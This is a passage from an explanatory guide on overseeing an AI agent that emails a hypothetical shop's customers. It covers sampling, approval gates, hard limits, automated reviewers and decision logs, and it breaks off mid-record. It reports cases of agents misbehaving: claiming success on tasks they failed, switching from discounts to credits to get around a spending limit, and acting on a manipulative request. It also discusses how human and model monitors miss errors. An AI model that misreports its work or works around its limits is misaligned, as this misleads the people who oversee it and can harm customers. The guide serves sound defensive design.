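The number of people affected depends on how "affected" is defined. *Accountability and justice*, the final report of an Australian Senate committee that argued for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia refers to more than 500,000 victims.

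The Robodebt scheme began in 2015. The published summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion.

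Complaints exposed this fault fairly early. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but neither their decisions nor several official inquiries stopped the scheme. Some recipients couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The records were supposed to mark vulnerable people for exclusion or extra help, but those marks often lapsed. So the people an error harmed most could be among the least likely to report it.

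The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It went online in 2013 and ran for almost two years without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which draws on records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, describes a major fault in how the system imported data, so that it often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed. An AI agent that messages customers without human review can make the same kind of mistake when part of a customer's record fails to arrive.

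Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a much lower figure for a review of about 28,000 cases. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest.

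The two reviews probably covered different cases. Government Technology reports at least 20,000 false accusations, which at a 93% error rate implies about 21,500 reviewed cases. Adding the 28,000 cases from the other review brings the sum close to the total of 53,633. If the reviews did cover different cases, the 93% rate does not apply to everyone MiDAS accused, but almost half of the accusations were wrong even in the group with the lower rate.

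Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals against fraud accusations ended with a finding of fraud. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't give the error rate for all cases. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many couldn't appeal in time.

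FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, had reported for about a year on innocent people whom the system accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, about two years after the first accusations, the agency said employees would start double-checking the findings. It expected to finish reviewing the old cases by July 2017.

Neither case is a close match for a shop's agent. Both systems demanded money, which gave people a strong reason to object, and they could take their objections to tribunals or appeal bodies. A shopper who gets a wrong email can delete it, so a shop should expect fewer complaints per error. One bad email also does far less harm than a false accusation of fraud, and a shop can switch its agent off without changing government policy. Robodebt is a particularly poor guide to how long a fault stays hidden, since officials had known about the objections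 for years. It is better evidence of what can happen after complaints arrive if the people who receive them have a reason to keep the system running. The wrong debts brought in money, as would a false claim about the last two pairs of boots at the hypothetical shop.

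## Which actions should a person review?

Human review works best when a person approves the few actions that are costly and hard to undo, and reads a random sample of the rest. Having someone approve every message would cost the hypothetical shop more than its discounts earn. It would probably also catch fewer errors than a manager might expect, because people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them closely.

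### Before, during and after sending

Before launch, a person can check the agent's instructions, discount rules and any fixed text. One check of fixed text covers every later message that uses it, which is how a manager used to approve Email A. The check is weaker when a model writes each message, because nobody has seen the sentences customers will receive. A shop can recover some of the lost protection by having an employee approve, say, 40 reminders for the agent to choose from.

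Every change to the instructions needs the same check. On the night described earlier, all 4,800 emails promised free returns, so an employee could have caught the mistake by reading one test message after the edit.

The shop could instead have a person approve every message. Reading 100,000 messages a week at 30 seconds each would take about 833 hours, the work of 22 full-time employees. At £15 an hour, this would cost £12,500 a week, while the shop expected its discounts to bring in only £7,200. The work would also be very dull, because with one wrong message in 200, a reader would go 100 minutes between errors on average.

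Sending only exceptions to a person is cheaper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its response to an American government consultation, proposed sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a reviewer. Suppose the shop's rules pick out 2,000 messages a week, and these contain half of the 500 errors. Reading them takes less than 17 hours, and one in eight is wrong, so the reviewer has a reason to stay alert. The other 250 errors still reach customers.

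The result depends on which actions the rules send to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure in which software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This is a sensible default because an action that nobody foresaw will wait for approval.

A person can also read a random sample of messages after the agent sends them. This *sampling review* takes far less time, but it measures errors and doesn't prevent them.

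### How a run waits for a person

Chase describes three ways for a background agent to involve a person. It can *notify* her of something it isn't authorized to handle, such as a contract that needs a signature. It can ask a *question* when it lacks a fact. It can also submit an action for *review*, and she can approve it, edit it or send it back with comments. The shop's agent might notify an employee that a customer has threatened to sue, ask whether a sale price still applies, and submit a £200 credit for review.

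Questions only help when the agent recognises that it doesn't know something. For example, an agent that has received another customer's orders by mistake has no reason to ask. Agents also differ greatly in how often they ask questions. At the rates in Microsoft's test of agents that start work unprompted, the shop would get 7,000 questions a week from Opus 5.5 or 41,000 from GPT-6.1 Sol, though the shop's tasks are simpler and would probably produce fewer.

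*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes two other ways to start a review that don't depend on the agent's own uncertainty. Designers can set checkpoints in advance, for example before every refund. A supervising program can also request human review when it detects a pattern across many runs, such as unusual behaviour or rising costs.

To wait for an answer, the program has to save everything it needs to continue. LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, stores the agent's state after each step, so a run can stop and resume later. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, documentation for a program that schedules computing jobs, sets out the process in detail:

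1. The agent produces a draft, and the program saves it and opens a request for a reviewer.
2. The run stops. In recent versions it takes up no processing capacity while it waits, so a review can last hours at no extra cost.
3. If the reviewer approves, the run continues with the draft. If she rejects it, the run fails.
4. If she asks for changes, the model writes a new version and the run waits again. By default, she can see up to five versions.
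5. If the company has set a time limit and it passes, the run fails. By default there is no limit.

If a reviewer doesn't respond to a proposed reminder before the time limit, the run should fail, since the customer loses very little. If the customer has asked for a refund, the shop should pass the request to a second person when the time limit expires, because leaving the customer without an answer would be another error.

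Airflow also lets people answer from a general list of pending requests, which doesn't display the draft. A reviewer can therefore approve a draft without seeing it, and the record will still show a human approval.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a proposal that has gone out of date. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a share-trading agent that sometimes had to wait for its operator's approval. The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on its first six proposals, and one waited 80.7 hours, over a weekend. After a delay like that, the woman who left the boots in her basket may have already bought them. Zhang's system recalculates each proposed change when the operator opens it, and shows the current share price beside the price that triggered the request. The shop's approval screen could likewise show any orders the customer has placed since the agent wrote the draft.

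### Sorting the shop's actions

The framework that sorts actions into three groups does so by reversibility and impact. A shop can usefully split impact into the money at stake and the number of people one fault could affect. It can also add novelty as a test, because nobody has measured how the agent performs on a new kind of task. The table applies these tests to four actions. The last two assume that the agent can also settle complaints and that the shop lets customers pay in instalments.

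| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Money at stake | People one fault could reach | Is it new to the agent? | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the boots | It can send a correction | Almost none | 100,000 a week | No | Instructions before launch, then a random sample |
| 10% discount code | It can cancel an unused code, but this will annoy the customer | £6 a sale | 20,000 a week | No | Discount rule before launch, then a random sample |
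| £200 credit after a complaint | Only until she spends it | £200 | Usually one | Often, because complaints differ | A person approves each one |
| Message about a missed payment | No, because she may already have worried or paid twice | One instalment | Thousands, if payment records fail to arrive | No | A person checks each one against the payment company's records |

The most serious answer in each row of the table should determine whether a person reviews the action, because an average would hide it. A message about a missed payment involves little money and nothing new, but if it is wrong, it falsely accuses a customer of not paying a debt. MiDAS made false accusations when data failed to import, so the reviewer needs the payment company's records as well as the shop's.

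Approving the credits would take little time. If the agent proposes 20 a week and each takes five minutes to review, an employee would spend 100 minutes a week on them. If the shop reviews only credits above a certain amount, that threshold should apply to the customer's total, as the limit on discounts does.

A fault in the instructions for the reminder or the discount code could affect thousands of people, so a person should review each change to those instructions. Reading a few messages on the first day is not enough, because an agent can start out accurate and later make things up, as AI Village's did. A hard cap on discounts would limit the damage between reviews.

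### How many messages to read

Suppose each message has a probability p of being wrong. A message chosen at random is right with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n such messages are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 0.5%, n is −2.9957 / −0.0050125, or about 597.7, so the shop needs to read 598 messages. Reading them at 30 seconds each takes about five hours, whether the shop sends 100,000 messages a week or a million.

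If the reader finds no errors in 598 messages, the shop can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.5%, which could still mean several hundred wrong messages a week. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of this size will contain three errors on average. But three errors are compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%, so one week's sample can't show whether the rate has doubled. Four weeks of samples, with about 12 errors in total, would narrow the range to roughly 0.3% to 0.9%.

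Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose one message in 10,000 discloses another customer's purchases. About ten people a week would receive such a message, but the sample would have only a 6% chance of including one, so the shop would take about 17 weeks on average to find the first. It would have to read almost 30,000 messages, which would take 250 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding one within a week. The formula gives every error the same weight, even though this one is much worse than a misspelt product name.

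If the shop knows roughly where serious errors are likely, it can read more of those messages. For example, if 200 baskets a week contain a gift card and the agent often gets these wrong, an employee can read all 200 messages in 100 minutes. The shop has to keep these results separate from the random sample, or they would make the overall error rate look too high.

Checking a sample of messages after they are sent is also too late to help the customers who received them. The shop could hold the 598 sampled messages until someone had read them, but this would stop only about three of the week's 500 errors. Spreading the reading across the week would help more, though someone would have to be reading overnight. At one message every 17 minutes, they would read roughly 598 in a week, and on the bad night they would have seen the false promise of free returns after about 170 emails instead of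 4,800.

### Do reviewers notice the errors?

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a person who reads a wrong message notices the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military. It attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about.

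Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of approval prompts in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and asks the user's permission before running certain commands. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

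If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, they would spend 833 hours a week to stop 68 of the 500 wrong messages. But that figure may not apply to the shop. The testers were not risking their own work, and a shop employee may spot a wrong price more easily than a programmer spots a bad command in the middle of a task. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these approvals with an automated reviewer, which it sells as part of the product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a bad sign for a job that involves reading thousands of similar emails.

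Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the two rates don't measure attention directly. But they fit the idea that people look more carefully at a small number of decisions with visible consequences.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. The agents' code may have improved, which would make less scrutiny reasonable, but the study had no direct measure of its quality. Approval of code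 written by human programmers in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

Other studies found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence for it was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their jobs, and stronger when paid online workers judged things they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both cadets at the American military academy and members of the public were more likely to discount correct advice from an AI than to accept incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure understates how often wrong advice changed their minds,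 because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

In the military and pathology experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who approves finished messages has no answer of her own to defend, so these results may overstate how well an approval gate would work. A shop could do what the experiments did for its £200 credits by having the employee read the complaint and enter the amount she thinks is fair before she sees the agent's proposal.

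The design of the approval screen also affects how well people review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will have a reason to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that handle files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. Some users had turned approvals off because they faced hundreds of requests in a session. Others were shown a command but not what it would do to their files. Likewise, an employee could judge a request to approve "£200 to a customer who has spent £90" more easily than a request to approve "credit code 7731".

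A company can also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. If the shop's employees take two seconds over a message that needs 30, they aren't really reviewing it. The sending program has to remove planted errors even when a reviewer approves them, so that they never reach customers.

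The random sample also has to be larger if readers miss more of the planted errors in such a test. If they notice 60%, a true error rate of 0.5% will look like 0.3%, and the shop has to read almost 1,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding an error. If they notice only 13.6%, it has to read about 4,400, which takes 37 hours instead of the five it would take if they noticed every error.

### A trading agent with and without approval

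Few published accounts describe the same agent running both with and without human approval. AllPath does, though it covers only one system, which is outside retail. The agent trades American shares and options at live market prices in a practice account, with no money at risk. Each night it reviews the day's activity and proposes changes to its own trading rules.

For two and a half weeks in August 2026, the operator had to approve each of these changes. He accepted four proposals and rejected two. One accepted change fixed a limit on the size of a holding, which had no effect because the agent had confused percentages with decimals. Both rejected proposals were to buy shares after their price had risen. The operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. The software checks had passed both proposals because neither broke a rule.

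For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval if they passed the software checks. All 56 passed. They included 19 new rules, and the operator later removed 11 of those, after a median of eight days. Zhang notes that the operator may have had other reasons to reorganise a strategy, so the removals don't show that all 11 rules were mistakes. At least four of the removals came from a single decision. The agent had added the same kind of rule to four strategies at once, and the operator removed it from all four on the same day.

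The operator is one of the paper's two authors, and the market changed between the periods, so the comparison can't show which arrangement was safer. It does show that he still reviewed the agent's rules after he stopped approving them, but about a week later. That delay does little harm in a practice account, but the hypothetical shop would send about 23,000 discounts in eight days, and removing a bad discount rule afterwards would not reverse any of them.

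Requiring approval also failed to catch some of AllPath's worst faults. For example, four strategies stayed in draft status for several days, so the software never watched for the price falls that should have made it sell. Every screen showed the strategies as normal, and no approval request appeared because there was no action to approve. The operator eventually found the fault himself. A shop would have the same problem if its agent silently skipped some customers. To find the problem, an employee would have to compare the list of abandoned baskets with the list of messages sent.

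### Should a person approve every message?

Andon Labs, which ran the vending machines and the café, thinks human approval has no future as a general safeguard. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reports the company's view that human approval won't hold at scale, and that the important question is how to align the AI systems that will eventually run things alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some support to the claim about scale. It describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review them, and warns that reviewers may disengage long before any visible failure.

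After the café's emails, Willison called for a person to review any outbound action that affects other people. His rule makes the company that runs the agent check those actions, rather than leaving strangers to find and correct the mistakes.

Andon Labs' practice has been closer to Willison's rule than its slogan suggests. In 2025, a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked one of its vending-machine agents to obtain new language-processing algorithms. The agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a licence, but a human reviewer stopped the email. Andon Labs found that it could not keep monitoring everything its models produced by hand, but it planned to keep having a person review high-stakes tool calls until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. In August 2026, according to the commentator Goryachev, people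 at the company reviewed and carried out a dismissal that its shop-managing agent had recommended.

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction. He lets software approve all his coding agent's commands because he doesn't want to click "approve" all day, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

Andon Labs is right about the 100,000 reminders. Approving each one would be expensive, and the evidence suggests tired reviewers would let most of the errors through. But this argument depends on volume, so it doesn't apply to 20 credits a week. Willison's rule is strongest where the recipient never agreed to hear from the company, or where a false message could frighten them or cost them money. Shoppers who signed up for marketing have agreed to receive reminders, but not false claims that they owe money.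 If the shop can't afford to check each message about a missed payment, it shouldn't let the agent send them.

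## What can automated checks catch?

A shop that has people read about 600 of its 100,000 weekly messages can still have software check all of them. Hard limits work for anything the shop can check against stored data, such as a price or a customer's past discounts. They cost little to run and are consistent, but they only cover rules that somebody thought to write. An *automated reviewer*, a second model that judges the first model's output, can assess things that code can't, such as whether a sentence is insulting. But it makes mistakes, often the same ones as the model it checks.

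### Limits on discounts

When the agent requests a discount code for the boots, the tool can check the request against the shop's limits before creating anything:

```
create_code(customer, basket, discount, key):
    if key is already stored: return the stored result
    if any lookup below fails: refuse and report

    # run the rest as one step, with no other request in between
    if customer is on the do-not-contact list: refuse
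    if messages_sent(customer, last 7 days) >= 2: refuse
    if customer has an unused code: refuse
    if basket contains a sale item: refuse         # no combined offers
    if discount > 10% of basket.price: refuse
    if basket.price - discount < basket.minimum_price: refuse

    if given(customer, last 90 days) + discount > £15: ask a person
    if given(everyone, last hour) + discount > £1,500: refuse and alert

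    add discount to the record of what the shop has given
    create the code, store it under the key and return it
```

The maximum discount and the minimum price overlap on purpose. In Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты провалили задания*, a Russian news report on failed AI agents, the co-founder of a software company says that agents asked to combine two 20% discounts sometimes arrived at 80%. He recommends using an ordinary program to check the final price against a minimum. The report also mentions a small shop that lost about 40,000 roubles because its discount software, written by an AI assistant, let customers use a promotion several times. The report gives no evidence for either story, but the second illustrates why hard limits, which are also software, need testing.

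The `given` function adds up discounts, store credits and goodwill refunds, and the tools for credits and refunds use the same record. A £6 code followed by a £10 credit therefore comes to £16, so the request goes to a person. Without this shared budget, an agent that reaches the limit on discounts can switch to credits, much as Project Vend's chief executive agent did. A refund for returned boots isn't a gift and shouldn't count towards the budget. But the tool has to confirm that the warehouse received the boots, or the agent could get around the budget by calling a gift a return.

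The hourly budget limits losses from faults that affect many customers at once. At £6 each, 20,000 discounts a week average about £714 an hour. If a bad edit made the agent attach a discount to every message, it would issue about £3,570 an hour and hit the £1,500 limit after 25 minutes. The alert matters as much as the limit because the budget resets every hour, and the agent could resume issuing discounts until someone fixed the fault.

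### Why the limits belong outside the prompt

A rule such as "never offer more than 10%" can go in the agent's prompt, the instructions it receives, but *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, found that policies in the prompt don't reliably prevent violations. All the violations in the study's tests used a tool that the agent had permission to use, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them. The software has to check the details of the request, such as the amount. A second model trained to do this reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with the prompt alone, so more than half still worked.

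Checks written in ordinary code can do better when the rule is exact. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that agents without such checks made at least 33 forbidden tool calls on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, while agents with them made none. The software refuses any call that breaks the written policy, so the zero follows from the design. The more informative result is that agents completed about as many tasks with the checks as without them. In another test, the checks cut the success rate of instructions planted to mislead the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%.

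Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that rules enforced in code helped an agent complete more tasks. They added four rules to the airline part of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the airline's policy forbids. With the rules, GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%. In 78% of its failures without the rules, no tool had reported an error. In one task, a simulated passenger lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, because the code checked the booking instead of relying on the passenger's claim. Without the rules, it succeeded in at most one run out of 16.

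The rules varied in accuracy. The one on cancellations blocked 161 requests, all of them correctly, but the one on baggage blocked 42, only two of them correctly. A shop could make a similar mistake by entering a minimum price of £600 for the £60 boots, which would block every discount on them. The shop can find such mistakes by running a new limit for a few days without enforcing it and reading a sample of what the limit would have blocked.

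The shop also needs a rule for what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the agent's request through, whereas *LEANGUARD* refuses it. The shop should refuse, as the pseudocode does, because failing to issue a discount costs it very little.

### Checking the message against the database

The limits on the discount code don't cover the email, which could promise 20% off when the code gives 10%. Before the email is sent, software can find every price, percentage, date and stock count in the draft and compare each one with the database. Having software fill in these figures, as it does with the discount code, is safer still.

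An automated check can verify a fact only if the message states it in a form the program recognises. A program that looks for figures such as "£30" or "50%" will miss "half price" and "back in stock by the weekend", which gives a date without a number. It will also miss a false promise of free returns. The shop could ban the phrase "free returns", but only if somebody had foreseen that the agent would use it.

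### What automated reviewers are good at

An automated reviewer receives the draft message, the data behind it and a list of questions. It can check whether the message insults the customer or pressures her unfairly, whether it calls an offer "just for you" when 20,000 people are getting it, and whether it suits someone whose last order arrived broken. If it finds a problem, it can hold the message for a person to review.

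Models have done well at narrow questions about a text they can see in full. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a reviewer based on GPT-4o checked whether each of 522 summaries of support conversations covered the customer's problem, recorded what the employee had promised and was true to the conversation. It beat ordinary human annotators on almost every metric when compared with an expert's answers, and it was about 15 times faster.

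Automated checks do much worse when the answer isn't in the text. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 616 of them, the agent failed but claimed success, for example by confirming a refund. Advani tested five models as reviewers on a sample, with several sets of instructions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a real success only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers tended to accept confident wording as evidence that the work was done.

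If the shop had people read the 10% of runs that the best AI reviewer in Advani's data rated most suspicious, they would see 13% of the false claims, barely more than the 10% expected from a random choice. With a simple statistical program trained on the wording of past runs, they would see 72%. But the program needed examples from the same business, and did much worse when Advani moved it between the airline and the shop. The AI reviewers were not the latest models, but even a better model can't tell from an email whether a discount code exists, so the shop should check its database, as Advani recommends for important cases.

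A reviewer model is also useless if nothing acts on its findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 test conversations confirmed 23 defects, such as items wrongly added to an order, but the automated check had passed all 100. In a set of 220 conversations, the reviewer model noted a possible fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the order or its confirmation, and the model filed all but one of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the notes or the scores, and checked only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules.

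### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an automated reviewer catches 90% of the shop's 500 wrong messages and wrongly holds 2% of the good ones. It stops 450 wrong messages and lets 50 through. It also holds 1,990 of the 99,500 good messages, so people must check 2,440 messages, about 18% of which are wrong. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 20 hours a week, compared with 833 hours to read every message.

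If *e* is the share of messages that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong messages that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of good messages that it holds, then the share of held messages that are faulty is

*ce* / (*ce* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

Because only 0.5% of messages are faulty (*e*), the share of good messages that are held (*f*) has a large effect. A reviewer that caught every error would stop another 50 faulty messages. Cutting *f* from 2% to 0.5% would free almost 1,500 good messages and save more than 12 hours of work, and nearly half of the messages still held would be faulty.

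These rates are assumptions, and published rates vary widely. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a model that graded answers to legal questions by comparing them with the official answers. The model rejected about 97% of the wrong answers, but also 15% of the answers that people considered right, often because they were vague. At those rates, the check would hold about 15,400 of the shop's messages, only 3% of them faulty, and sorting them would take 128 hours.

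The study closest to the shop's task is *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, by Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) at the bank Capital One. They trained models to judge whether marketing texts broke a given requirement, such as a duty to disclose fees. The best model was right 66.5% of the time on invented texts, half of which broke the rule. Its results imply that it flagged about 41% of the acceptable texts. At that rate, the shop would hold about 41,000 good messages a week. The models were very small, so a shop with a leading model should do much better. But accuracy on a test where half of the texts are bad doesn't show how much work false alarms cause when only one text in 200 is bad.

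Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of models that check answers against source documents, people re-examined 25 flagged answers that the test had labelled as good. They found that 22 contained a genuine error, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. A shop that measures its automated reviewer against imperfect labels could therefore count correct flags as false alarms.

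*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the staff of MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools. The company's automated reviewers had flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. An update to one reviewer's model cut the share of texts that passed its factual accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day, though the texts were no worse.

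MagicSchool chose a model for each question and told the reviewers to flag only clear and serious failures. For most questions, it ran the same model up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the text. The share of flags that identified real problems rose from 24 of 4,002 to 43 of 88. The new reviewers also caught all 570 serious failures the company invented as a test. But those failures were deliberately obvious, so the test doesn't measure how many subtle failures the stricter standard misses.

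### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

The shop could add a second reviewer to catch the 50 errors that the first one misses. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1%, or five messages out of 500. In general, if both miss a share *q* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by asking models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs of answers, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With that value, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%, so the two reviewers together would miss 30 messages instead of five. The correlation is uncertain because 400 pairs contain few errors. Its likely range of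 0.42 to 0.68 corresponds to 24 to 36 missed messages.

The second reviewer also raises false alarms. If these have the same correlation, the shop would hold about 860 more good messages a week, adding about seven hours of work to catch 20 more errors. The shop could instead hold a message only when both reviewers object, which would reduce the good messages held from 1,990 to about 1,130 but let 70 errors through.

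Buying the second model from another company doesn't seem to help much. On the same pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. Hard questions, which would make any two reviewers fail together, seem to explain little of this. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on another. But they judged difficulty by how small models did, so they may have missed whatever makes a question hard for a strong one.

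Leading models shared far fewer errors with small models (correlation 0.07). In theory, pairing a leading model with a small one that missed 35% of errors would leave about 23 errors uncaught, compared with 30 for two leading models. But if the small model also misjudged 35% of good messages, it would hold about 35,000 of them.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors were so similar that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous,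 so a few of these errors may be reasonable readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best of 15 models scored 90.5% on questions about Colombian law, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A model that reviews the agent's messages can also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. A model used as a judge marked these shared wrong answers as correct. If the agent tells a shopper that a pair of boots is waterproof only because leather boots often are, a reviewer that makes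 the same error will let the sentence pass.

The reviewing model would probably catch the claim if it had the product record, and supplying the record is cheaper than adding a third or fourth model. The record has to come from a source independent of the agent's instructions. On the night when an employee mistakenly added free returns to those instructions, a reviewer that read the same instructions would have found all 4,800 emails correct, while one that read the published returns policy could have objected to the first email.

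### What neither kind catches

| Error | Hard limits | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% discount, or a price below the minimum | Yes | Not needed |
| Discount, credit and goodwill refund that add up to too much | Yes, with a shared budget | No, if it sees one message at a time |
| Promised refund that the shop never paid | Yes, by comparing messages with payments | No |
| Wrong price or date | Yes, if the message gives it as a figure | Often, if it has the correct data |
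| Promise of free returns | Only if somebody banned the phrase | Often, if it has the real policy |
| Insult or unfair pressure | Only words on a list | Often |
| Third reminder in a week, or one to somebody who opted out | Yes | No, unless it has her history |
| Another customer's orders in the message | Yes, if a second identifier doesn't match | No, because the message agrees with its data |
| Discount for somebody who would have paid full price | No | No |
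| Accurate, polite message that should not have been sent | No | No |

Only a control group can reveal the loss from the discount in the second-to-last row. For the last row, suppose the shopper called the shop an hour ago because her previous boots had split and hurt her foot, and the employee noted the call in a system the agent doesn't read. The reminder about the new boots has the right price, she has agreed to marketing, and it is her first message that week. Both kinds of check would pass the reminder, and so would a person who saw only the message and the data behind it.

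Once the shop knows about such a case, it can connect the two systems and add a rule against sending reminders to anyone with an open complaint. The thank-you email to Rob Pike is harder to prevent this way, because no stored fact about him would have let a program or a second model predict that he would be furious to receive it.

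## What should be logged?

Suppose a shopper buys boots because an agent's email called them waterproof, and they leak. The employee who handles her complaint needs to know what the email said, where the claim came from, which versions of the model and instructions were in use, whether a person or an automated check approved the message, and who else received the same claim. An archive of sent emails would show only what the email said.

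A *decision record* is the stored account of one action. For this email, it might look like this:

```
record       r-58213
trigger      basket_abandoned, event e-90417, basket b-3306, 5 Oct 15:00:02
customer     4817; email fingerprint 9c1f in basket, 9c1f in customer record
data         copied 15:00:03
             basket:   1 pair of boots, £60.00
             product:  waterproof = yes (supplier file F-212, 28 Sep)
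             orders:   3 in the past, none since 14:00
             consent:  marketing email, 12 March last year
versions     program 8.4, discount model 17
             instructions 42, last edited by employee 12 on 1 Oct
             language model requested: writer
             language model that answered: writer-0814
offers       none: chance of sale 10%, expected profit £3.00
             10%:  chance of sale 14%, expected profit £3.36 (chosen)
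message      "Your boots are still here. They're waterproof, so
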